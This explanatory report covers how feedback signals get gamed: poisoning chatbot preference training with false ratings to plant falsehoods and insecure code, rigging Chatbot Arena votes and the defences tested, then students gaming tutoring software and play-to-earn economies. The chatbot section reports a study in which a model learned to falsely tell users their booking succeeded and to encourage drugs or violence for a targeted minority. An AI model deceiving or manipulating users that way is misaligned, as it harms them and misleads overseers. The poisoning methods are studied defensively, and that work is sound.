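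The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how soon it levels off. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the model's current answers, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall. If training makes an upvoted answer more likely only through a broad shift in the model's answers, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly falls. To reduce the loss much, the model has to learn what distinguishes the upvoted answers. Because the same weights produce every answer, this also changes its answers to related questions that nobody rated.

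Because of the levelling-off, each rating affects the model less as training proceeds. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a rating has only about 3% of its original effect once the answer's $r$ is 50 above the reference point. A 100-word answer reaches that point if each word becomes about 1.65 times as likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit in this levelling-off. If a user gave a thumbs-up to an answer that training has made very unlikely, the click may well have been a mistake, and it has almost no effect under KTO.

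This protects the model from a false rating only if other ratings push the opposite way. At the start of training, $r$ is 0 for every answer, so a false thumbs-up affects the model as much as an honest one. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when people disagree about the same two answers, a KTO update favours the majority's choice if likes and dislikes have equal weight, whereas DPO can favour the minority's in the worst case. But if nobody else has rated the subject, the majority's choice is simply the choice of the person gaming the ratings.

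Rare ratings also get more weight. If a product collects ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down. This weighting is sensible when users are honest, and it lets the method handle very lopsided data, but it also multiplies the effect of a fake thumbs-up. Meta's oversampling of hearts had a similar side effect.

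### Planting false facts with ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who can only ask a chatbot questions and rate its replies can plant a falsehood in it. The attacker gets the model to give a false answer some of the time, then rates the false answers up and the true ones down. The 2025 version of the paper gave inconsistent figures for how often the model chose the false answer before training. The results here come from the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, which gives a rate of 5% for invented facts.

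The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training changes). Each training set had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One of the false facts was that an animal called a "wag" exists. After training the model with KTO, the researchers asked it to choose between the true statement and the false one. It chose the false one 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how closely the attacker's conversations resembled the test questions. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed around 60%, so a developer who checked only that test would not have noticed the problem.

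The attack had a larger effect when it promoted false financial news. The model chose false headlines, such as one about a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, about 81% of the time, up from 34%. The starting rate was high because small models readily make things up about finance. In a third experiment, the attacker rewarded code that skips a security check on the website it connects to, which would let an eavesdropper read or alter the traffic. Given a secure and an insecure version, the model then chose the insecure one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. But when it wrote its own code, 60% of its solutions had the flaw.

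Honest feedback did little to counter the false news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. They suggest this is because the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the honest ones concern other subjects and neither help nor hinder the attack. The same was true of Hardt and colleagues' marked résumés.

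### How realistic the attack is

The researchers did the gaming themselves and put the results directly into the training data, so they tested only whether the model got worse. The size of the decline depends heavily on how they questioned the model.

The multiple-choice tests supplied the false answer, so the model only had to prefer it, whereas chatbot users normally ask open questions. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the invented animals and false news mostly disappeared. The model went back to its usual answers in every test with up to 5,000 training examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. False content appeared only when they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of answers. A single user rating answers is unlikely to supply half of a company's feedback.

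The insecure code is a worrying exception because it appeared in open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues think strengthening a behavior that a model already has is easier than overturning a fact it has learned. Plenty of code on the internet skips the security check, so the pattern had presumably appeared many times in the model's training data before anyone rated it.

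*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between preferring a text and writing it. The experiment used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to teach two models to take a negative stance on AI whenever the subject came up. Both models learned to prefer the planted response in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. The attacker could write both answers in each pair, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

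The training method also matters more than Hillel and colleagues allow in *LLM Hypnosis*. The false answer appeared in 51% of multiple-choice tests and 65% of open-ended answers with KTO, but in 11% and 5% with DPO. This looks more like evidence that DPO resisted most of the attack, at least with this amount of data, though the paper calls the two sets of results comparable and its abstract states that the effects persist under both methods.

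An attacker who had to supply ten percent of the million examples that Meta used for its reward model would need 100,000 ratings. A hundred might be enough if only the number matters, but the experiments stopped at 10,000 ordinary examples, and the pattern may not hold at a hundred times that size. The ordinary examples also came from a general collection, whereas in a real product thousands of people ask about the stock market, and some would mark down a false headline. Hardly anyone asks about wags, so obscure subjects are the more plausible target.

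The models were small by current standards. Hillel and colleagues got GPT-5, a much stronger model, to give the false answer 43% of the time, but they couldn't train it on the ratings. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. A company might discard repetitive conversations or, as Meta did, train on other scores alongside user reactions. The experiments therefore show that ratings alone can change what a small model does, particularly in code, but not that one user could change what a commercial chatbot states as fact.

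### Rigging a leaderboard

Votes on a public leaderboard are an easier target, because a rating there has an immediate and visible effect. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score $s$ such that

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

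Keeping models anonymous is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite, but it is weak protection because models have recognisable styles. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell more than 95% of the time whether a given model had written an answer, mostly from the words in the answer.

A cheat can vote for a favoured model whenever it appears, but with more than 190 models on the site, any one of them appears in only about 1% of contests. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, noticed that votes in other contests can also change a model's ranking, because the scores all depend on one another. A developer who wants to lift model T above model U can lower U's score by casting a false vote against it when it faces a third model, or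 raise T's score by casting a false vote for a model that T has often beaten, since T's earlier wins then count for more.

Min and colleagues tested this offline by adding rigged votes to about 1.7 million past votes across 129 models and recalculating the ranking. The table gives the average number of places gained by models that started around 92nd.

| Rigged contests | Vote only when the favourite appears | Vote in every contest |
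|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

The paper describes the method as improving rankings with only hundreds of new votes. On average, though, each of the first five places took about 1,000 votes, so "hundreds" presumably refers to the easier cases. Honest votes again offered little protection, since adding up to 100,000 of them from other users reduced the cheat's gain by about one place on average.

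These figures are for a cheat who knows which models wrote the answers. When the cheat lacked that information in half of the contests, the gain from 20,000 contests fell from ten places to between four and six. Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation in which software had to guess the models' identities and the cheat didn't know how the site picked its pairs. The two versions of their strategy gained five and three places on average. But that simulation had only 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, and rankings based on fewer votes are easier to change.

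Huang and colleagues, who worked with the site's developers, found that moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes. The figures in the table are much higher partly because Min and colleagues count every contest, while Huang and colleagues count only those in which the attacker votes. To find 696 contests worth voting in, the attacker would have to enter about 45,000 prompts.

### Defences against rigged votes

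Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack on an undefended leaderboard would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises the target model. Their proposed defences are meant to raise this cost. Requiring logins makes each extra account cost something, and limiting votes per account forces the attacker to open more accounts. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need new ones, which they estimate would cost about $2.20 each. The 45,000 prompts needed to reach first place would then cost roughly $99,000. A large AI company could still afford that, but a hobbyist probably couldn't.

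Min and colleagues tested three ways to catch the votes themselves:

- **Suspending repetitive voters.** Someone who waits for a favourite abstains almost every time. Suspending users after a long run of identical choices, even a run of 100, removed 80% of that person's gain. It does nothing about a cheat who votes in every contest.
- **Comparing voters with the crowd.** A statistical test flagged people whose choices differed from those of normal users. By voting normally about 20% of the time, a cheat could cut the detection rate to 20% while giving up less than 15% of the gain.
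- **Discarding surprising results.** The site can drop any vote for a model that the existing scores make a clear underdog. When they discarded wins by models with less than a 30% chance, the gain from rigging every contest fell from about ten places to six or seven.

The last defence also discards honest votes. If a model has a 29% chance of winning, the filter would remove all of its legitimate wins. If the existing scores underrate a model, the filter makes it harder for honest users to correct them.

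Chatbot Arena already had bot detection, rate limits and a check for malicious users before either paper appeared, and it was adding logins and another bot test. In January 2025, its operators knew of no real attempts to rig the ranking. This is mildly reassuring, but a cheat who imitates normal voters would be hard to notice.

### When votes become training data

A rigged vote changes the leaderboard scores but not the models themselves. It becomes part of a training signal only if someone uses the votes to train or choose a model. The platform, then called LMArena, told visitors that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release.

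LMArena directly shares some of its anonymised data with researchers, including prompts, votes and which models competed. The release leaves out full conversations, so anyone who wants to train on it has to get the models' answers elsewhere. Since September 2025 the company has also sold detailed evaluations, based on its users' feedback, to AI developers and other businesses.

Votes can also influence a product less obviously, when a company uses them to choose which model to release. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2025 critique by researchers who had submitted the model Aya Expanse and learned that some companies were privately testing several variants of a model on the site. If a company tests ten variants and releases the one with the most votes, the votes have shaped its product without being used in training. The company has also selected for luck and for any rigging that favoured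 the winner.

Who is harmed depends on the type of attack. A developer who rigs leaderboard votes for its own model wants the publicity and knows not to trust the resulting rank. The harm falls on rivals, on customers who choose a model by its rank, and on anyone else who trains on the shared votes in good faith.

The platform has since tightened its rules for developers. Under Arena's policy, updated on April 30, 2026, an unreleased model's score is preliminary until the public release, and the developer must give the site access for at least 30 days. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release, and provides for its removal from the leaderboard if the released model differs. These rules cover what developers submit and don't make false votes easier to detect.

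The reward for a high rank has probably grown. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has also added a ranking for alignment, which covers faults such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Developers may want to rank well on it for reasons beyond advertising.

### Models that learned to win easy approval

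In the simulations described so far, people mislead a system. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports an influential experiment on the reverse, in which the system learns to manipulate people whose approval is easy to get. The researchers trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, through repeated rounds of KTO, with other language models playing the users and supplying the ratings. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail because of a technical error they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and after a few rounds the chatbot told them that the booking had gone through.

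In another setting, users described personal problems to a chatbot as if to a therapist, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to take drugs or act violently. The chatbot learned to encourage everyone when all users gave such ratings. When only 2% did, it learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves and gave the rest sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the difference.

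This is reward hacking rather than gaming, because the simulated users weren't trying to change the chatbot. But it shows that a few people's ratings can create behaviour that nobody else sees. Williams and colleagues point out that users could do this on purpose, and train a model to misbehave only with people who share their profile. This would work much like the unusual dash in the freelancers' résumés.

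No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general. In one setting, they describe the set-up as unrealistic. Their case rests on the 2% result, since it requires only that a small minority rate this way. The behaviour also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't a quirk of one small chatbot. (OpenAI's trouble with a flattering update to GPT-4o came the following year.)

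### Filtering out bad feedback

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into each round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, this training did little to stop the harmful advice, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could make a developer overconfident.

The researchers then had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and discard harmful ones before training. This helped in several settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter let this behaviour through, and it is harder to object to. Adding a filter, like retraining a lending formula, changes which behaviour is rewarded.

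A similar judge would catch the most blatant bad feedback from real users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which examines logs of real conversations, includes a user who praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. Training on this praise would reward the violation. The user may have been sincere, so a search for dishonest users would miss the case, but checking the answers would probably catch it.

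Subtler feedback is harder to judge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a judge model that reliably preferred an original answer to a deliberately damaged copy. When a model revised its answers using feedback, the revisions fixed more of the problems than versions written without it, but the judge still tended to prefer those versions. A filter built on such a judge could therefore discard honest complaints that would improve the answers.

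Statistical filters look for ratings that stand out. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested several on poisoned preference pairs for image generators. Some did worse than chance, flagging a smaller share of the poisoned pairs than of the clean ones. The attacker had designed the poisoned pairs to look normal. The paper also tested training methods that tolerate bad data, most of which assume that errors are random. These methods weakened the false signal without changing its direction, and further training amplified it again.

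*SAFER* (2025) compares random and deliberate errors in the preferences used to train reward models. The experiment reversed between 0.5% and 5% of these preferences. Reversing them at random changed very little, but choosing them using internal features linked to safety made the reward models much worse at judging safety while leaving their judgement of ordinary chat intact. A company that tests its system with random noise will therefore underestimate what a determined attacker can do. The attacker in this experiment could see and change the whole dataset, which a user can't. A company can also use the same features to find labels it should repair.

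If the number of false ratings on one subject matters as much as Hillel and colleagues found, a company could limit how many ratings it accepts from one account or on one narrow subject. A user with many fake accounts (Sybil accounts) could get around the first limit but not the second. However, the second would also exclude ratings from many honest users who had all noticed the same fault. Strategyproof training would remove the reason to lie, but thumbs-up data are too sparse for it.

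## Classroom studies of students who game tutoring software

In the simulated attacks, researchers wrote the false feedback themselves. Classroom studies provide evidence from real users. Observers have sat in lessons and watched students get through computer exercises without learning the material. *Gaming the System*, Baker's look back at this research, dates the first report of such gaming to 1973, when students used teletype machines. The reward students game is progress, since the program lets them move on once it estimates they have learned enough.

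### How a tutor estimates what a student knows

A tutoring program can't observe directly whether a student has learned a skill, such as choosing the scale for a graph. It has to infer this from right and wrong answers. A widely used method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, keeps a probability $L$ that the student knows the skill. It needs a starting estimate and three other settings:

- **Slip** ($S$) is the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly.
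- **Guess** ($G$) is the chance that a student who doesn't know it answers correctly.
- **Learning** ($T$) is the chance that a student who doesn't know it learns it during one exercise.

After each answer, the program revises $L$ by Bayes' rule, much as the video app revised its guess about who likes cats:

$$L' = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S)+(1-L)G} \ \text{ if right}, \qquad L' = \frac{LS}{LS+(1-L)(1-G)} \ \text{ if wrong}$$

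It then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the exercise:

$$L_{\text{next}} = L' + (1-L')\,T$$

The program sets more exercises on the skill until the estimate passes a threshold, commonly 0.95, and then moves on to the next skill.

Suppose the starting estimate is 0.30, slip is 0.10, guess is 0.20 and learning is 0.10. The chance that a student knows the skill and answers correctly is 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.27. The chance that she doesn't know it and answers correctly is 0.70 × 0.20, or 0.14. A right answer therefore raises the estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and the allowance for learning brings it to 0.69.

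### Clicking through hints and guessing

Many tutoring programs offer a series of hints for each step, and the last one, the "bottom-out" hint, gives the answer. Some students click through the series too fast to read it. According to LearnLab's *Help abuse*, they typically study the last hint for a while and then do what it says. The other main form of gaming is systematic guessing, such as typing 1, 2, 3, 4 until the program accepts a number, or ticking every box in a multiple-choice question.

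The effect of gaming on the estimate of a student's knowledge depends on what the program records. Suppose a student who doesn't know the skill copies three answers from bottom-out hints, which give the answer. A program that records the answer she finally enters would count three correct answers, while one that records a mistake whenever she asks for a hint first would count three mistakes.

| Estimate that she knows the skill | Copied answer counts as correct | Hint request counts as a mistake |
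|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one exercise | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| After two | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| After three | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The first program rates the skill as mastered and moves her on, while the second correctly rates it as not mastered and keeps giving her exercises.

Under the second rule, the same habit can make the program underestimate a student rather than overestimate her. Suppose a student knows the skill and has an estimate of 0.90, but asks for a hint to save time. If the program records the hint as a mistake, her estimate drops to 0.58. She then needs two right answers to pass 0.95, whereas one would have been enough without the hint.

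In 2004, about 5% of American middle and high schools used a family of programs called cognitive tutors for algebra or geometry. These programs inferred what a student knew from success on the first try, which defeated most systematic guessing because the first guess was usually wrong. But patient students could still get through, because the program eventually ran out of problems and repeated old ones, and a student might remember the answers. Teachers also reported moving slow students on to keep them from falling too far behind the class.

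### The 2004 observations

Those details come from *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, the 2004 study by Baker, Corbett and colleagues that introduced the term "gaming the system" to this field. The team followed 70 students aged about 12 to 14, in five classes at two suburban American schools, through a two-period lesson on scatterplots. An observer watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, out of the corner of the eye, in an order set before class. The team made 563 observations, about eight per student, and tested each student before and after they used the tutor.

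The tutor worked well overall, raising the average score from 40% to 71%. Students spent 11% of their time chatting about other things and only 3% gaming the tutor, but gaming was the only kind of time-wasting with a clear link to the final score. Its correlation with that score was −0.38, about as strong as the link between prior knowledge and the score, and it was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge and general achievement. The correlation for off-task chatting was −0.19, which could be due to chance.

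The students who gamed most also knew least at the start, so the useful comparison is with equally weak students whom nobody saw gaming.

| Group | Students | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed most | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, equally weak at the start | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All students never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The gap of 24 points between the first two groups is large, but with only eight students in the first, it did not meet the usual standard for ruling out chance (p = 0.10). The observations were also sparse. Only about 17 of the 563 (3 per cent) recorded gaming, and observers saw 17 students gaming at least once. They must have caught most of these students only once, so the distinction between heavy and light gamers is unreliable, and some of the 53 others probably gamed unobserved.

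### How common gaming is

Later estimates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. LearnLab cites a study of a geometry tutor in which students abused hints on 36% of their actions, or 14% if a rapid burst of requests counts as one action. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues split the logs of a chemistry tutor into clips of eight actions and found gaming in 33% of the clips, though only ten students took part (*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, 2026).

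Huang, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, used software that looks for 13 patterns of guessing and hint abuse, such as three similar answers in a row to the same question, the first two of them wrong. It flagged 16% to 18% of actions in three experiments with an algebra tutor, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies of other maths tutors. In a trial with American seventh-graders, a detector based on the same patterns flagged under 5% of twenty-second clips but flagged 94% of students at least once. Only about one in eleven students gamed in at least 10% of their clips.

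### Harmful and harmless gaming

Some students game and still do well. Researchers who build detectors therefore distinguish "gamed-hurt" students, who game and learn little, from "gamed-not-hurt" students, who either knew the material already or learned it anyway. Detectors trained on one group of students could identify the gamed-hurt students in another group better than chance, though they usually did better on the group they were trained on. But the labels depend on test results, so a student who would have learned more without gaming can still count as not hurt.

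Skipping to the answer can also be a sensible way to study. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that some students use the bottom-out hint as a worked example because they find the general hints before it too abstract. A detector that measures only how fast students click can't distinguish these students from those who copy without thinking.

Huang and colleagues also report that the same pattern can help or harm learning depending on the type of exercise. The evidence is weak, because only three of the 35 correlations they calculated between patterns and learning passed even a lenient statistical test, which is about what chance would produce.

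### Why students do it

Boredom doesn't seem to explain the 2004 results, because the eight heaviest gamers spent about as much of their time on other kinds of time-wasting (15%) as students who never gamed (14%). Baker and colleagues suggest that some gamers may care more about finishing than about learning, while others may have decided after early failures that they're no good at maths, and so avoid the hardest steps.

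Later experiments give the second explanation some support. In all three of Huang and colleagues' experiments, students who rated themselves as worse at maths gamed the tutor more, but only in a version that gave more intensive practice on difficult skills. Differences in test scores before the lessons did not appear to explain this.

The design of tutoring software may affect gaming more than the characteristics of the student do. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis in which interface features, such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints, accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming. That was more than five times as much as student characteristics, such as interest in maths, accounted for.

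Zhang and colleagues also asked their ten students to think aloud. In clips with gaming, the students spoke more (105 words on average, against 74), commented more on hints and errors, and planned less. They conclude that gaming takes mental effort and may be a misdirected form of self-management. This is plausible, but the higher word count is weak evidence of effort because reading a hint aloud also adds words. The participants were also paid volunteers who knew that a researcher was listening. Baker warns against relying on laboratory studies of gaming. A colleague told him that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to, whereas in classrooms they typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away.

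### Does gaming cause poor learning?

A student who copies an answer misses a chance to practise, so some harm is likely. The harm is hard to measure because a student who finds a topic difficult may both game more and learn less, and an early test doesn't capture everything that makes the topic difficult for her.

Huang and colleagues found that such comparisons can be badly misleading. In their first experiment, with 129 students, gaming had almost no correlation with learning (−0.02). In the original version of the tutor, students who gamed more even tended to score higher at the end because of the order of the exercises. Stronger students reached the later units sooner, and those units had drop-down menus, which invite guessing, so these students appeared to game more.

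After the researchers adjusted for exercise type, prior knowledge and practice, the correlation between gaming and learning was −0.18. They had chosen these adjustments partly because they strengthened the link with poor learning, so this figure is weak evidence of the link. The same adjustments gave −0.20 and −0.36 in two later experiments, which is better evidence because the researchers had settled the formula beforehand. These correlations still don't establish that gaming caused the poor learning.

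An experiment that reduced gaming and changed nothing else would show whether gaming itself harms learning. The closest attempts also changed the lessons. Huang and colleagues cite an educational game whose students learned more than those with an ordinary tutor, and lower levels of gaming the software accounted statistically for the whole benefit. But the experiment randomized only which software students used, not how much they gamed it, so another effect of the game could have reduced gaming and separately improved learning.

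### When gamed records train the model

Gaming can also harm students who don't game if developers use many students' records to set the slip, guess and learning values. Suppose the program counts copied answers as correct, and so many students copy that the fitted guess value rises from 0.20 to 0.50. A correct answer is then weaker evidence that a student knows the skill. An honest student whose estimated probability of knowing it starts at 0.30 now needs six correct answers in a row to pass 0.95, instead of three.

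Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, tested what happens to models trained on such records. They treat gaming as data poisoning, although students mostly want to finish the lesson, unlike an attacker who plants false ratings to change a chatbot. They used two sets of real records from American maths tutoring software. One had 942,752 entries from 1,709 middle-school students, and the other had 240,237 actions by 59 high-school students over a school year.

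They altered 5%, 25% or 50% of the training records to imitate gaming, and trained three kinds of model:

- Bayesian knowledge tracing
- the Additive Factors Model, a logistic regression that takes account of how often a student has practised a skill
- Deep Knowledge Tracing, a neural network that reads the sequence of answers

The researchers then used each model to predict answers in records they hadn't altered. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

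| Simulated behaviour | Change to the records | Average change in AUC | Largest fall reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless guessing | Right answers become wrong | −15.2% | −28.1% |
| Hint abuse | Bursts of hint requests, half of them followed by a quick right answer | −1.8% | −8.6% |
| Systematic guessing | Wrong answers, then a right one | about 0% | −5.2% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 15.2% would lower a model's score from 0.75 to about 0.64. The hint figures come only from the larger set of records, because the other tutor had no hint button that the team could imitate. Altering half the records generally did two to three times as much damage as altering 5%, which is closer to the amount of gaming in most classrooms. In a few tests, the altered records slightly improved the predictions.

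The simulation by Liu and colleagues probably exaggerates the damage from careless guessing, because it marked students' correct answers as wrong. A real guesser often doesn't know the skill, so her wrong answer is accurate evidence. The simulation is closer to a student who knows the skill and asks for a needless hint. The researchers also gave the fake answers realistic timings, such as one second per guess, but these couldn't affect the results because the models used only the student, the skill and whether the answer was right.

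The small effect of hint abuse isn't very reassuring either. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If copied answers led a model to overestimate every student's chance of success without changing that order, its AUC would stay the same, but the tutor would move everyone on too early. Liu and colleagues leave the study of errors in mastery estimates to future work. The test records also came from real classrooms and presumably contained some gaming, so they weren't a clean measure of what students knew.

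The paper proposes finding gamed records with methods from computer security that flag unusual data without needing experts to label examples first. It doesn't test any of them. These methods might catch half-second answers, but they would have trouble in a class where gaming is common, because gamed records would no longer be unusual.

### Attempts to stop it

Many designers have tried to make gaming harder. They gave cognitive tutors a series of hints partly because students had overused an earlier button that gave the answer at once, but students then learned to click through the series. Baker and colleagues warned in 2004 that this could become an arms race, and that poorly designed defences might hurt the majority of students, who don't game much.

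Later tests give some support to that warning. When Murray and VanLehn (2005) delayed each hint by ten seconds and advised students to ask only when they needed one, students used fewer hints but did no better overall. Those who knew least at the start may have benefited, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

Baker's team tried responding to individual students instead. An animated dog looked pleased when a student made an effort and annoyed when the student gamed, and the program gave extra exercises on the material the student had gamed through. According to the Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System*, this halved the frequency of gaming. Test scores also improved compared with a control group, though this may have been due to the extra exercises rather than the drop in gaming.

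The trial with American seventh-graders compared four ways of teaching algebra over nine half-hour sessions. The 1,976 students in the analysis had been assigned at random to one of these:

- an ordinary tutor with immediate hints and feedback
- the same problems with one attempt each, and no hints or feedback until the end of the set
- *DragonBox*, a puzzle game in which students free a dragon from a box
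- *From Here to There!*, a game in which students rearrange expressions on the screen

Delaying the hints and feedback made both main forms of gaming impossible during the exercises, but it probably lowered the scores of average students by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Only the most persistent gamers, about 5% of students, may have benefited. *DragonBox* probably improved scores by slightly less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and there was little sign that its effect depended on how inclined students were to game. *From Here to There!* made almost no difference to the average student and probably harmed the students most inclined to game.

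These results suggest that turning lessons into a game isn't a remedy in itself, and that withholding help from everyone does more harm than good. They are uncertain, however, because researchers could observe gaming only in the first group and had to estimate from earlier tests and background data who would have gamed in the others. The estimated chance that the true effect was in the opposite direction was about 10% for the main differences between gamers and other students.

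Designers can also write hints that give students less to copy. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes software for a university logic tutor in which students build proofs step by step. The software predicted when a student was about to take an unproductive step and offered a hint without being asked. It treated a single quick, poor step as a reasonable guess, and a run of them as a sign that the student needed help. The hints gave only part of the next step, because students in other systems had misbehaved on purpose to trigger free help.

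Students who got these hints later produced shorter proofs in less time than a control group that had to ask for hints. This is a good result for the tutor, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving partial hints, and the main measures of behaviour were whether students got help when they needed it, not how much they gamed. (The approach assumes that rapid guessing can be a request for help, which fits the finding that weaker students game more.)

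### Tutors built on language models

Students can ask a chatbot for the answer instead of clicking through hints. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tools. Of the 400 with tools designed to guide students through questions and hints, 66.5% were mainly attempts to get answers. The other 100 came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their work, and 92% of those were mainly attempts to get answers.

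GPT-5 did the classification and agreed fairly well with human raters on this measure. But asking for answers isn't always gaming. One of the guided tools gave students past exam questions to practise on, so seeking answers was part of its purpose. Kobler and colleagues say students often pasted in assignment questions, but human raters saw no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they checked. The courses also differed in subject and level, so the gap between 66.5% and 92% can't be attributed to the tools alone.

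Kobler and colleagues compared two tutors in the same biochemistry course. The first asked guiding questions but gave the answer if a student insisted. The second, which students used later in the semester, withheld the answer until they showed some understanding. Students' resistance to guidance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with the first tutor and 0.33 with the second. Kobler and colleagues note that end-of-semester pressure may explain part of the increase. They didn't measure how much the students learned, so the stricter tutor may still have taught them more.

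Student ratings would be a poor guide to which tutor is better. In a separate set of 100 conversations with ChatGPT, Kobler and colleagues found no correlation between students' satisfaction and whether they were exploring ideas or seeking answers (−0.02). Preference tuning on such ratings would do little to favour teaching, even if every rating were sincere.

Students may also leave a strict tutor for another chatbot. *Relying on LLMs* (2026), a small interview study, includes five students who used language models to complete course quizzes. Four admitted that when a deadline was near, they copied answers and didn't go back to them. One said he studied the material if it would be on the exam, and "otherwise, I just copy the answer". Two of the students interviewed about quizzes said they would switch to another model if theirs refused to give answers.

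If the quiz belongs to an adaptive tutor, a student can get around the first-try rule by copying answers from an outside chatbot. The tutor receives a correct answer on the first attempt, with no hint requests. Three such answers would take the student in the earlier example from 0.30 to 0.98, and the student could avoid suspicion by waiting a minute before typing each one.

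## Records from play-to-earn games and a token-paid AI network

Play-to-earn games reward players with tokens that they can sell, so gaming the reward can make them money, whereas a student who games a tutor gets out of an exercise sooner. The games record tokens on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, so outsiders can follow payments and trades in detail. It's much harder to tell who runs an account or whether a person is playing.

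### How a play-to-earn economy works

In *SoK*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how tokens move through a play-to-earn game. Tokens enter circulation when the game pays players for winning battles or completing tasks, and leave when players spend them in the game, for example to breed a new pet. The game then either "burns" the tokens, by sending them to an address from which nobody can retrieve them, or puts them into a treasury that may pay them out again. Players can also sell their tokens on a market to other players or investors.

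Many games have two kinds of coin-like token. One has a limited or scheduled supply, and investors buy it to fund the game. The other is for everyday use, and its supply can be unlimited. The pets and other unique items are non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which players can also trade.

Suppose 1,000 players each earn 100 tokens a day and use 90 in the game. Together they sell the remaining 10,000 tokens each day to outside buyers, who spend $1,000 a day, so a token costs 10 cents. Then one operator starts 500 bots, programs that play automatically. Each bot earns 100 tokens a day and uses none.

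| | Tokens issued per day | Tokens used | Tokens sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 players | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 cents |
| 500 bots join | 150,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 1.7 cents |
| 600 players then leave | 90,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 1.9 cents |
| No bots, but 1,000 players use only 40 tokens each | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 1.7 cents |

The bots increase the number of tokens issued by 50%, but the number for sale grows sixfold. The value of a player's daily earnings falls from $10 to $1.67. Someone who plays for a living will probably quit then, while a bot that costs 50 cents a day to run still makes a profit of more than a dollar. When 600 players leave, the glut hardly shrinks, because those players were also the ones using tokens. The bots' share of the rewards rises from a third to more than half.

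The last row has no bots at all, yet the price falls just as far because players have lost interest in using the tokens. A collapse in price therefore isn't evidence of bots. (The example assumes that outside buyers always spend the same amount, and that players don't use more tokens when they get cheaper.)

### The rise and fall of Smooth Love Potion

The best-known play-to-earn game is Axie Infinity, by the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis. Players battle with teams of three pets called Axies. Winners earned a token called Smooth Love Potion (SLP). Players used SLP and some of the investors' token, AXS, to breed more Axies.

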